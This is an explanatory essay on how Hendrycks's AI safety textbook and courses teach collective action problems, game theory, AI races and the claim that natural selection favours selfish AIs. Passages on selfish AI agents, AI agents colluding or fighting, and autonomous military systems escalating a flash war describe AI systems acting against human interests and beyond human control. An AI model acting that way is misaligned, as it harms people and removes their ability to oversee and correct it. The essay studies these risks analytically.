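# Collective action problems and evolutionary pressure in AI safety textbooks

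## The textbook chapter and the games it starts from

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. One example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. Economists, biologists and scholars of war studied these problems for decades before AI safety courses covered them. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and its courses have mostly taught how to make one system at a time do what its developers intend. Some now also cover what happens when many companies, states and AI agents compete, and each has good reason to act in ways that leave all of them worse off.

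The fullest textbook treatment is chapter 7, "Collective Action Problems", of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. The book is for upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates. The chapter is about 84 pages long and assumes no knowledge of game theory. The chapter's five parts cover motivation, game theory, cooperation, conflict and evolutionary pressures, in that order.

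The chapter's thesis appears early, in the heading "Steering each agent ≠ steering the system". Even if every AI system were loyal to its operator and every operator meant well, their interactions could still produce a result that none of them wanted. Hendrycks illustrates this with a forest, an example that goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins. In the Rockefeller forest of Northern California, the trees average more than 350 feet. Height brings a tree light only because it keeps the tree out of its neighbours' shade. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light and use far fewer resources to grow. But trees cannot agree to stay shorter, so they all grow tall. Hendrycks finds the same structure in long working hours and military budgets, where competitors give up something they value for an advantage that vanishes once their rivals do the same.

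The trees did not choose to grow tall; short trees lost out to tall ones over many generations. A government that raises its military budget makes a decision, and it could make a different one or sign a treaty. Hendrycks treats the two as versions of one process. The game theory in the chapter requires agents who calculate, so the forest example belongs in the chapter's last part, on natural selection, which requires only variants that spread at different rates.

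Hendrycks also divides the risks, "crudely" by his own account, into two sets. Multi-human dynamics occur between the companies and states that build and adopt AI. He fears that competition will lead people to hand over power gradually, even to AI systems that remain under control. Multi-AI dynamics occur among the AI agents themselves, which might behave selfishly, cooperate in ways that harm people, or threaten and fight one another. He uses the same games for both sets, though a finding about companies does not automatically hold for software agents.

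### One round, two prisoners

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In Hendrycks's version, the police have caught Alice and Bob breaking into a house and hold them in separate cells. The police can prove trespass but need a confession to prove the pair planned a burglary. The table shows the years in jail for each pair of choices, with Alice's listed first.

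| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 1, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice confesses** | 0, 8 | 3, 3 |

If Bob stays silent, Alice goes free by confessing instead of serving one year. If Bob confesses, she serves three years by confessing instead of eight. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Bob faces the same possible sentences, so both confess and serve three years.

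That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If Alice alone switched to silence, her sentence would rise from three years to eight. Yet joint silence would shorten each of their sentences by two years, so it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Steven Kuhn points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) that for the argument to work, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and need not guess what the other will do or even whether the other is rational.

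"Better off" here refers only to the players. One of Hendrycks's everyday examples is a pair of shopkeepers who undercut each other until both earn less. Their customers benefit from the lower prices, but Hendrycks notes that the model leaves them out. An agreement among AI companies would also raise the question of who else it affects.

### Changing the payoffs

One solution is to penalize defection (here, confessing). Hendrycks imagines a criminal gang that punishes anyone who confesses, with a penalty as bad as three years in jail. A lone confessor then suffers the equivalent of three years instead of none, and two confessors suffer the equivalent of six each. The sentences for a prisoner who stays silent do not change.

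If Bob stays silent, Alice now prefers to stay silent too, because she serves one year instead of three. If Bob confesses, she still prefers to confess, because she serves six years instead of eight. The game has become a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or desert each other for a hare. It has two Nash equilibria, joint silence and joint confession, and both players prefer the first. Neither player has a dominant strategy any longer, so Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do.

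The size of the penalty matters more than the example suggests. With Hendrycks's figures, any penalty below one year leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, and any penalty above five makes silence dominant. A penalty between one and five years produces a stag hunt. At exactly three years, a prisoner who thinks the other is equally likely to confess or stay silent expects four and a half years in prison whichever they choose. That prisoner would do better to confess if the penalty were lighter and to stay silent if it were heavier.

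Hendrycks compares this to regulation, which changes what an AI company can expect to gain from a risky strategy. On these figures, a company facing a moderate fine would cut corners only if it expected its rivals to, instead of doing so whatever they did. To stop cutting corners, it would also need some assurance that its rivals would not cut them, which a fine alone does not provide.

His other remedy is to make the agents more altruistic. Hendrycks argues that if Alice and Bob each cared about the other's years as much as their own, they would converge on cooperation, because joint silence has the lowest total. This doesn't quite follow. Joint silence leads to two years in all, joint confession to six, and a single confession to eight. An altruistic Alice who expects Bob to confess will therefore confess too, since that reduces the total from eight to six. This kind of altruism also produces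 a stag hunt, though a more favourable one, in which silence is the better choice even if Bob is as likely to confess as to stay silent. Joint confession, the worse outcome for both, is still an equilibrium.

### Many rounds

Few companies or states deal with each other only once. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can reward cooperation or punish defection in the next round. Whether this encourages cooperation depends a good deal on what the players know about when the game will end.

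Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they both defect because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, cooperating in the ninth gains them nothing, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Hendrycks concludes that defection is "still the dominant strategy" when the agents know how often they will meet, and repeats the point at the end of the chapter. This is a slip, because defection dominates only in the final round taken by itself. Over the whole game it is the equilibrium outcome, but it is not the best strategy against every opponent. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, staying silent in the first round and then copying Alice's previous move. If Alice confesses every time,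 she goes free once and then serves three years for each of the other nine rounds, 27 in all. If she stays silent for nine rounds and confesses in the tenth, she serves nine years.

The difference matters in practice because a known deadline harms cooperation less than the word "dominant" suggests. An argument from dominance works for anyone who knows their own payoffs, but backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. The players must also keep believing this after a long run of cooperation that contradicts it. Kuhn reports that people in long games of known length behave much as they do when the length is open, except in the last few rounds. He also cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues that if each player thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat, two rational players can cooperate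 in equilibrium until near the end.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose there is a fixed chance of another round after each one, and Bob again plays tit-for-tat. If Alice always confesses, she serves no time for this round and three years for every later one. If she always stays silent, she serves one year for every round, including this one. With these sentences, silence is better for her once the chance of another round exceeds one in three. But if Bob always confesses, Alice should too, however long the game lasts. Both patterns are equilibria, and so are many in between. Hendrycks is right to insist that repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

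### Tit-for-tat and its reputation

Much of the optimism about repeated games goes back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs, and every program played every other over many rounds. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament against a small field. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that it also won the second, which had 62 entrants, all of whom could study the first result before designing their programs.

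Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament without ever outscoring its partner in a match. A program that always defects scores at least as well as its partner in every match, but two such programs score poorly against each other, and the tournament ranked programs by their average score over all matches. Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand its strategy.

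Later work has been less favourable to tit-for-tat. Researchers held new tournaments for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one closest to the original design. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that tit-for-tat won again in a reconstruction of the 1980 contest, but that the original field was especially favourable to it. The researchers then added every other strategy they could obtain. According to their post about the work, *A new preprint* (2025), the best of Axelrod's entrants finished sixteenth, and almost all of the fifteen strategies above it had been trained to respond to context by reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial and reward. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarised a comparison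 of 195 strategies, in which the winners were still nice and reciprocal but also adaptable and slightly envious.

Hendrycks writes that tit-for-tat "very frequently won tournaments", and also that the success of any cooperative strategy depends on which others are in the population. The second statement has held up better. It means that a strategy that works well among today's AI agents may do badly once the mix of agents changes.

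### Many players

The players act as a group in the last step. Hendrycks's example is a shared project in which some members let the others do the work. Let *b* be what each member receives when everyone else contributes, and *c* what each member gives up by contributing.

| | Everyone else contributes | Everyone else free rides |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **You free ride** | *b* | 0 |

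Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing oneself. Its payoff is higher by *c* in both columns, and also when some contribute and others do not, so it is the dominant strategy. But if *b* is larger than *c*, a group in which everyone contributes does better than one in which nobody does.

The table leaves out the share of a contribution that comes back to the person who made it, which hardly matters in a large group but can matter in a small one. Economists study this with the public goods game. For example, ten people get $10 each, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and divided equally among them. If everyone contributes all their money, each ends with $30. If one person contributes nothing, that person ends with $37 and the others with $27. Each $10 contributed returns $3 to the giver, so holding back gains $7 whatever the rest do. With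 a hundred people, the gain rises to $9.70. With two, it disappears, because each giver gets back $15 for $10. The table therefore fits a crowd of polluters better than a handful of leading AI developers, each of which would bear a noticeable part of any harm it caused.

Hendrycks offers two remedies. Mutual coercion works through norms and reputation, as when neighbours disapproved of people who ignored health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. External coercion works through laws and sanctions, and his examples include proof of vaccination as a condition of entry and taxes on private cars. In terms of the table, both add a penalty for free riding, and once that penalty exceeds *c*, everyone does better by contributing. There is no middle range like the one between one and five years in the prisoners' case, because free riding saves the same *c* whatever the others do, whereas confessing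 saved Alice one year or five, depending on Bob.

Hendrycks puts voting, epidemics, climate change and arms races under this model, but real group problems are often less regular. Kuhn observes that a supporter whose vote would decide an election does better to cast it, so abstaining is not strictly dominant. Arms races depart from the model in a more worrying way. A lazy member of a project team leaves the others with a little extra work, but a state that keeps its weapons after all the others have disarmed can subjugate them, which leaves them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a holdout a foul dealer, as distinct from an ordinary free rider. A single foul dealer may cause a disarmament agreement to fail, whereas a vaccination campaign can succeed despite some free riders.

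## How collective action and evolution entered AI safety teaching

Researchers in AI governance wrote about collective action before AI safety courses taught it. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviewed that literature and argued that developing AI with adequate safety measures would require collective action. Hendrycks's teaching at the time took a different approach to society.

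### From defensive tools to competing agents

In 2021 and 2022, Hendrycks and others set out a machine learning safety programme with four parts. Robustness meant keeping a system reliable in unusual conditions or under attack. Monitoring meant detecting a system's faults and hidden behaviour, and alignment meant getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to improve the defences and institutions around AI systems, for instance by detecting intrusions into computer networks or giving officials better forecasts.

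*Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* uses the same four headings. It announced an eight-week course that Hendrycks designed for students with a background in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The Center for AI Safety also ran a summer programme in 2022. In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the programme's manager, Woodside, counted 63 graduates and described the work as intense and at times very difficult.

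Systemic safety uses machine learning as a tool. A company that installs a better intrusion detector is safer whatever its rivals do. But the detector doesn't change the company's reasons for releasing a product before it has finished testing, if it expects a rival to release first. To explain that decision, a course has to cover how each company's gains and losses depend on its own choices and those of its rivals. Some defences also raise a collective action problem, because a company that publishes what it has learned about an attack bears the burden while its competitors share the benefit.

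Hendrycks addressed competition directly in a March 2023 paper, where he argued that natural selection will tend to favour selfish AIs. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. He also presented the argument to general readers in a *TIME* essay and to students in a lecture. The undated lecture slides, titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, are labelled "Introduction to ML Safety", so he was teaching the argument in a course for machine learning students before it had its own textbook.

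Most of the slides concern evolution. Collective action appears towards the end, where Hendrycks explains why giving each AI system a good objective might not be enough. He uses a model from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people move house unless more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even this mild preference produces a highly segregated town. Hendrycks concludes that "aligned agents do not necessarily yield aligned outcomes", and he later put a similar slogan at the start of the textbook chapter.

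In Schelling's segregated town, everyone has the neighbours they wanted, so the result is bad only by some further standard, such as the value of a mixed town. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two prisoners who both confess are worse off by their own standards than if both had stayed silent. A student who has seen only Schelling's model has learned that a group can produce an outcome nobody planned, but not why its members might be unable to escape an outcome they all dislike.

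The slides also give systemic safety a new meaning. In the earlier programme, machine learning was meant to help institutions do their work, whereas in the lecture institutions are meant to restrain AI agents. Hendrycks now pairs systemic safety with a Leviathan, a collective of agents that restrains selfish behaviour by others. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the power that keeps people from preying on one another. Hendrycks wants people to build such institutions early, and points to the internet, whose designers gave little thought to safety and left lasting security problems.

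Near the end Hendrycks sets his view beside one that concentrates on training. The table puts some of his contrasts in plainer words.

| | Training goes wrong | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of AI systems that matter** | One dominant system | Many |
| **The dangerous system** | A fanatical optimizer with a flawed goal | A selfish agent, like an invasive species |
| **Misalignment** | Any amount is fatal | Some amount is inevitable |
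| **Remedy** | One watertight solution | Domestication |
| **What people should prevent** | Sudden extinction | A lasting state that is bad for people and AIs |

Domestication is evolution in which humans control reproduction and select for traits they want. The left-hand column simplifies the opposing view, since a researcher can work on training objectives without believing that every flaw is fatal. Still, the contrast explains why Hendrycks began teaching political and economic theory to engineers. If some misalignment will always remain, and many AI systems compete, then safety depends partly on institutions that keep working after training ends.

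Three months after the paper, the argument appeared in an introductory text, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Most of their work is for AI researchers, but the overview addresses "a wide audience" with stories, pictures and a simplified style. It sorts the risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, organizational accidents are unintended, and rogue AIs arise from the difficulty of controlling the systems themselves. An AI race is structural, in that companies or states give up safety for speed or power because rivals may do so. For each cause, the overview offers scenarios, practical suggestions and a description of what success would look like.

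Hendrycks and colleagues placed evolutionary pressures in section 3.3, under the AI race, after military and corporate competition. This order presents natural selection as a long-run effect of rivalry between people. Accordingly, they recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, all of which act on the people who compete. In the March paper, Hendrycks had also proposed shaping AI agents' motivations and limiting their actions.

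### The textbook and the course built on it

The Center for AI Safety put the textbook online in 2024, and Taylor & Francis published the print edition that December, dated 2025. Hendrycks made a version of the overview the first chapter, so the book covers evolution twice, in about five pages near the beginning and about thirteen in chapter 7. Systemic safety is still covered under that name, but only in about two pages of the chapter on single systems. "Collective Action Problems" is the longest of the eight chapters, over twenty pages longer than "Single-Agent Safety".

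Game theory takes up about 34 pages of the chapter, conflict and cooperation about 15 each, and evolutionary pressures less than a sixth of the chapter. Hendrycks covers evolutionary game theory in an appendix on the book's website, but it has no section of its own in the printed book. It studies how strategies spread through a population, which connects the chapter's games to natural selection. A second online appendix covers further ways to sustain cooperation.

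In the introduction, Hendrycks writes that most people think about AI risk with implicit models, which he wants to replace with "explicit, time-tested models". That description fits the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had studied for more than seventy years. It fits the evolutionary part less well because, although natural selection is among the best-tested ideas in biology, Hendrycks had published his application of it to AI only the year before. A student who reads about the prisoner's dilemma and this application in the same chapter could easily assume they are equally well established.

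The Center for AI Safety's *Collective Action Problems*, a web page summarizing the chapter, recommends eight works, including Schelling on the use of military threats, Axelrod on cooperation, and a 2025 report on risks from many interacting AI systems. The list includes Hendrycks's own paper arguing that natural selection will shape AI, but nothing by the paper's critics.

The Center launched a free online course together with the book. The first run lasted from July to October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week personal project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Students needed about five hours a week and no technical background. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a newsletter reviewing the year, reported 240 participants. The course reached more people in its first year than the Center's two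 online rounds of Introduction to ML Safety in 2023, which about 100 people went through, though the Center does not give the number who finished the new course.

Further rounds followed in the spring and summer of 2025 and the winter of 2025–26. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, the winter round had eight weeks of teaching, including an introductory week on machine learning that experienced students could skip. Each week participants spent two to four hours on readings, lectures and short assignments, and 90 minutes in a facilitated video discussion. They then had four weeks for a project, and received a certificate if they had attended the taught phase and submitted some work. The Center describes game theory, bargaining theory and evolutionary theory as "different lenses" on competition in AI, and lists their use among the features that set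 the course apart from others.

The intended students also changed. Introduction to ML Safety was for people who might go into empirical AI research. To recruit scholars of politics and international relations for the winter round, Edson (2025) sent *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* to the European Political Science Association's mailing list. These scholars would probably already know the chapter's material on war and bargaining, and could judge it better than most machine learning students. The course also spread beyond the Center. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, announced on its *Courses* page that it would switch to the new course in 2024–25 because of its broader scope.

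It is harder to tell how much participants learned from chapter 7. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* names the five best projects from the spring and summer rounds of 2025. They cover attacks on systems made up of several AI agents, whether China will centralize its computing power, an optimization method under attack, confidence in benchmark scores, and ways for insiders to make AI safer. None has a title about natural selection or collective action. But participants could choose any topic related to the course, and the Center was picking the best work, so these five projects are weak evidence of what the other participants learned.

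In October 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) used *AISN #83* to announce a free introductory AI safety course on Coursera. Hendrycks calls it an abridged and updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover AI's capabilities and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. Competition, the subject of the textbook's longest chapter, could come up in any of them but no longer has its own unit.

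### How strongly each version states the claim

Over the same years, the evolutionary claim appeared in several strengths.

| Text | Wording | What it commits its author to |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper, March 2023** | Selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development | Selection might outweigh other influences |
| **Lecture slides, opening claim** | Selection "will dominate", and advanced AIs "will be selfish" | A prediction about the outcome |
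| **Overview, June 2023** | Selection "may lead to selfish traits" | A possible outcome |
| **Newsletter, end of 2023** | Selection "will lead to selfish AIs" | A prediction about the outcome |
| **Textbook, chapter 7** | Selection "will promote" selfish AIs | The direction in which selection pushes |
| **Book's website** | Generalized Darwinism "may also provide a useful lens" | A way of looking at the problem |

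Generalized Darwinism is the view that natural selection acts on anything, living or not, that varies, is retained and spreads at different rates. Center for AI Safety staff summarized the March paper in one sentence of their newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), and left out the paper's qualifier "may".

The wording varies between bolder and more cautious with no steady trend, partly because the sentences address different questions. The textbook's "will promote" is about the direction of a pressure, while the paper's "may be a dominant force" is about its strength. The two claims are compatible because competition could favour selfish AIs at every step while developers' choices in training and testing still kept most AIs from becoming selfish.

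The slides' opening claim, that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection will dominate, is harder to defend. When Hendrycks sets out the argument in steps a few lines later, the second step is only that natural selection may be a dominant force, so it follows at most that advanced AIs may be selfish. Elsewhere in the slides he gives what seems the better account. He writes that his argument is "a question of degree" because the conditions for natural selection already hold, and that the intensity of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is. On that account the size of the effect is something to measure, but Hendrycks assumes it is large when he writes that natural selection "will dominate".

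Because of these differences, what a class could count as evidence depends on which source its teacher uses. If developers competed hard for years and their AI systems stayed unselfish, that would be evidence against the opening claim of the slides. It would not refute the paper's claim, which is qualified with "may", but it would make that possibility seem less likely. No observation could refute the website's statement that the theory may be a useful lens, because that statement is not a prediction.

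### Reception

Few independent reviews appear to discuss chapter 7. The publisher printed three endorsements at the front of the book, all from academics in computer science or engineering. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, comes closest to the chapter's subject, praising the "clear-eyed account of the coordination problems" that societies will have to solve. David Krueger of Cambridge recommends the book to anyone who wants to understand the full complexities of AI risk.

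Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more guarded. Barak calls the book the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and thinks it worth reading "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments", if only because it covers both the technical and the social side of the field. Barak does not name those arguments, which may or may not include the evolutionary claim. Neither Bengio nor Krueger mentions natural selection. Endorsements are a poor guide to a chapter like this one because publishers choose them to recommend a book, and none of these three is by an economist, a scholar of war or an evolutionary biologist.

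## Models of racing between AI developers and between states

Hendrycks treats two kinds of AI race as versions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a corporate race, companies release or adopt AI before making it safe, because they fear losing customers and investment to a rival. In a military race, states do the same with weapons and command systems. He also gives each race its own model, in which companies compete for a prize by taking risks and states arm because they fear each other.

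### Bidding with risk

The attrition model describes racing between companies and goes back to biologist John Maynard Smith's 1974 work on conflicts between animals. Hendrycks describes it as an auction in which companies bid risk instead of money. Each company chooses the probability of catastrophe it will tolerate, and the one that tolerates the most wins the whole prize if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The loser cannot take back the risk it took, so this is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays, win or lose. Hendrycks compares it to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

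Hendrycks concludes that if two competitors understand the state of the race equally well, their bidding will use up a third of the expected value. A company that values the prize at *X* and would lose *X* in a catastrophe would therefore accept a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Hendrycks adds that market pressure may lead companies to value winning almost as highly as survival, in which case they might run a one-in-three risk of destroying humanity. He also expects more than one such race. If each carried a one-third risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through three would be 8 in 27, or about 30 percent.

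### Where the one-third comes from

The 33 percent figure comes from work on great powers. In *AI Governance* (2022), the political scientist Allan Dafoe imagined a leader for whom winning a race would be as good as nuclear war would be bad. He concluded that this leader should accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war in order to race.

Dafoe took the one-third figure from *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007), which Hendrycks also cites. In a chapter on auctions, the computer scientist Noam Nisan considers two bidders who each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. On average the bidders pay one-third in total, or one-sixth each. The item is worth one-half to the average bidder, so the average payment is a third of the average value. Nisan works this out for auctions in which only the winner pays, and he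 proves a general theorem that extends it to all-pay auctions.

The one-third is therefore an average over bidders with different values. In an all-pay auction of this kind, a bidder who values the item at 1 bids half that value, while one who values it at one-half bids a quarter of that value. The result also assumes that neither bidder knows the other's value. If both know that the item is worth the same to each of them, which is closer to Hendrycks's two well-informed competitors, the average bid rises to half the item's value. Dafoe also mentions research on two-player contests for political favours, in which the rivals together spend half the prize, or a quarter each if they spend equally. The average share each competitor spends can therefore be a quarter, a third or a half, even in closely related contests.

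A simpler calculation reaches one-third without an auction. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe. With probability 1 − *p*, one of the rivals wins *X*, and with probability *p* both lose *X*. If competition continues until the two together can expect to gain nothing, then

(1 − *p*)*X* − 2*pX* = 0,

so *p* = 1/3. This fits Hendrycks's description better than the auction does, because a catastrophe destroys the prize, whereas an auctioneer always hands over the item. For a single actor facing the same stakes, only one loss counts. Its expected gain reaches zero when (1 − *p*)*X* − *pX* = 0, at *p* = 1/2. The table adds the case in which a catastrophe costs ten times what the prize is worth.

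| Risk at which the expected gain is zero | Loss equals the prize | Loss is ten times the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Single actor** | 1/2 | 1/11 (about 9%) |
| **Two rivals** | 1/3 | 1/21 (about 5%) |

Two rivals break even at a lower risk than a single actor because they have one prize between them but would both suffer the catastrophe. Competition still isn't safer, because a single actor can take its time and run far less risk than the most it would accept, whereas rivals push each other towards the limit. The danger in the model depends on the assumption that competition uses up the whole expected gain, and the break-even risk depends on how bad the competitors think a catastrophe would be.

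The model is too optimistic about companies leaving an AI race. A company that leaves can still suffer a catastrophe that its rival causes, whereas a bidder who leaves an auction pays nothing, so the company has less reason to leave. Hendrycks also doesn't say whether the one-third risk is for each company or the total. If two companies each had an independent one-third risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be five in nine.

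Dafoe gives several reasons why a real race could go worse than the model predicts. Leaders may be facing such a contest for the first time, and nobody has experience of the risks they are estimating. When pride or the survival of a regime is involved, backing down can mean losing more than was originally at stake. If leaders cannot see how careful the other side is, each may believe their own side is more careful and take more risks in response. Hendrycks adds that races may favour competitors who underestimate the danger.

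In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues write that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His estimate probably matches the model by coincidence, but it suggests that leaders can knowingly run risks of this size.

### The security dilemma

Hendrycks models racing between states as a security dilemma, a concept the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. Two peaceful countries monitor each other's armed forces. When one sees that the other has stockpiled better weapons, it builds up its own to match. The other then feels less safe and builds up further, so the two race even though neither is competing for a prize. The spiral starts because weapons for defence look much like weapons for attack, and it continues because, as Dafoe stresses, no authority above states can enforce a promise.

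Hendrycks's main example is the nuclear arms race, and he expects military AI to follow the same course. A country that automates part of its forces can fight faster, so its rivals must automate too or fall behind. Dafoe suggests that an AI race could be harder to end than the nuclear one. Once a country could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, further warheads added little to its security, whereas each advance in AI could bring a new advantage. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons and much more valuable for civilian purposes.

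According to Hendrycks, neither superpower could safely hold back alone, just as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. But his story of two peaceful countries fits a stag hunt better, because each would be content not to arm if it could trust the other not to. His remedy also depends on this preference. He suggests that if one country regulates AI strictly at home, others may see this as a sign of commitment and become more willing to accept an international standard. Such reassurance works in a stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state that learns its rival will hold back has as much reason to arm as before.

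### Flash war and the autonomous economy

Hendrycks extends both races to many players and describes where each might end. The military race could end in a flash war, in which autonomous AI systems start and escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. For example, several countries might put AI systems in charge of their defense, with authority to retaliate. If one system mistook something harmless for an attack and retaliated, its target's system would respond to what was now a real attack. The war would then spread, even though each system was acting to defend its own country.

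The term "flash war" recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but countries might not recover from a flash war. Hendrycks doubts that keeping people in the chain of command would be enough. If AI systems told soldiers to retaliate, safety would depend on the soldiers disobeying. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made a similar choice in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on.

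De Neufville and Baum distinguish problems whose outcome depends mainly on one actor from those that need contributions from many. Preventing a flash war is the second kind, because one faulty system can start it. If each of ten countries had a 1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that set off retaliation, the chance of at least one such alarm would be almost 10 percent in a year and about 63 percent in ten years. If one country made its own system perfect, those figures would barely change.

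Racing might lead countries to let AI systems decide to retaliate, but an error would then be enough to start the war. Countries could therefore lower the risk by agreeing to delay retaliation until people had checked the warning, even if they kept competing in other ways. But a delay is a disadvantage when the attack is real, so this narrower agreement would face the same competitive pressure.

The corporate race could end in an autonomous economy, which people can no longer steer because they have handed too many decisions to AI. In this race, companies contribute to the common good by keeping human workers, so replacing them is free riding. Hendrycks argues that automation is each company's dominant strategy, since a company that keeps its staff loses ground to faster and cheaper rivals. Automation becomes harder to reverse with every round as companies come to rely on AI. Dafoe describes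 a more general process in which competition erodes anything people value, such as privacy or equality, if it slows a competitor down.

Hendrycks uses the security dilemma here too, although a company that automates to cut its wage bill isn't defending itself against an attack. His conclusion depends on all the companies preferring to avoid an autonomous economy. Some might not, since their owners could profit while workers bore the loss. The problem would then be a conflict between owners and workers, which an agreement among companies would not solve. Unlike states, companies have a government above them, which can tax or restrict automation within its borders. It may hesitate to do so if foreign companies continue to automate.

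### More teams and more information

De Neufville and Baum point out that a race isn't always dangerous and may bring useful AI sooner. It becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the shared interest in safety. How sharply they conflict depends on how much a developer gains by skimping on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this gain as a variable in its model.

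In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team. If *µ* is large, a highly capable team can win without sacrificing safety. As *µ* approaches zero, the teams give up all precautions.

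A second variable, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium in three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

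| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity ½** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity ½** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises with more information, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead.

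Extra teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at one-half, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The model also shows that Hendrycks's one-third is a special case. In his example, winning is worth *X*, losing is worth nothing and a catastrophe is worth −*X*. Losing is therefore halfway between the other two outcomes, which corresponds to an enmity of one-half. At those stakes, the risk of disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* ranges from nearly certain to almost zero, depending on *µ*. When capability hardly matters, the teams don't stop at one-third. A team that drops out would still suffer the winner's disaster, so it always gains by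 being slightly more reckless than its rival.

The finding about information does not directly contradict Dafoe's view that transparency is important for restraint. He is concerned with whether rivals can observe one another's risky behaviour, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about capability. Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model conflicts with the finding more directly. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about capability only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that keep making choices could also use that knowledge to check whether a rival is holding back.

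The effect of the number of competitors is less disputed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether the level of risk, people's own attitudes to risk or their position in the race mattered most, and found that falling behind led people to develop unsafely. These participants behaved more like the weak team that gambles than like the strong team that cuts corners to protect its lead. But participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a company or a state.

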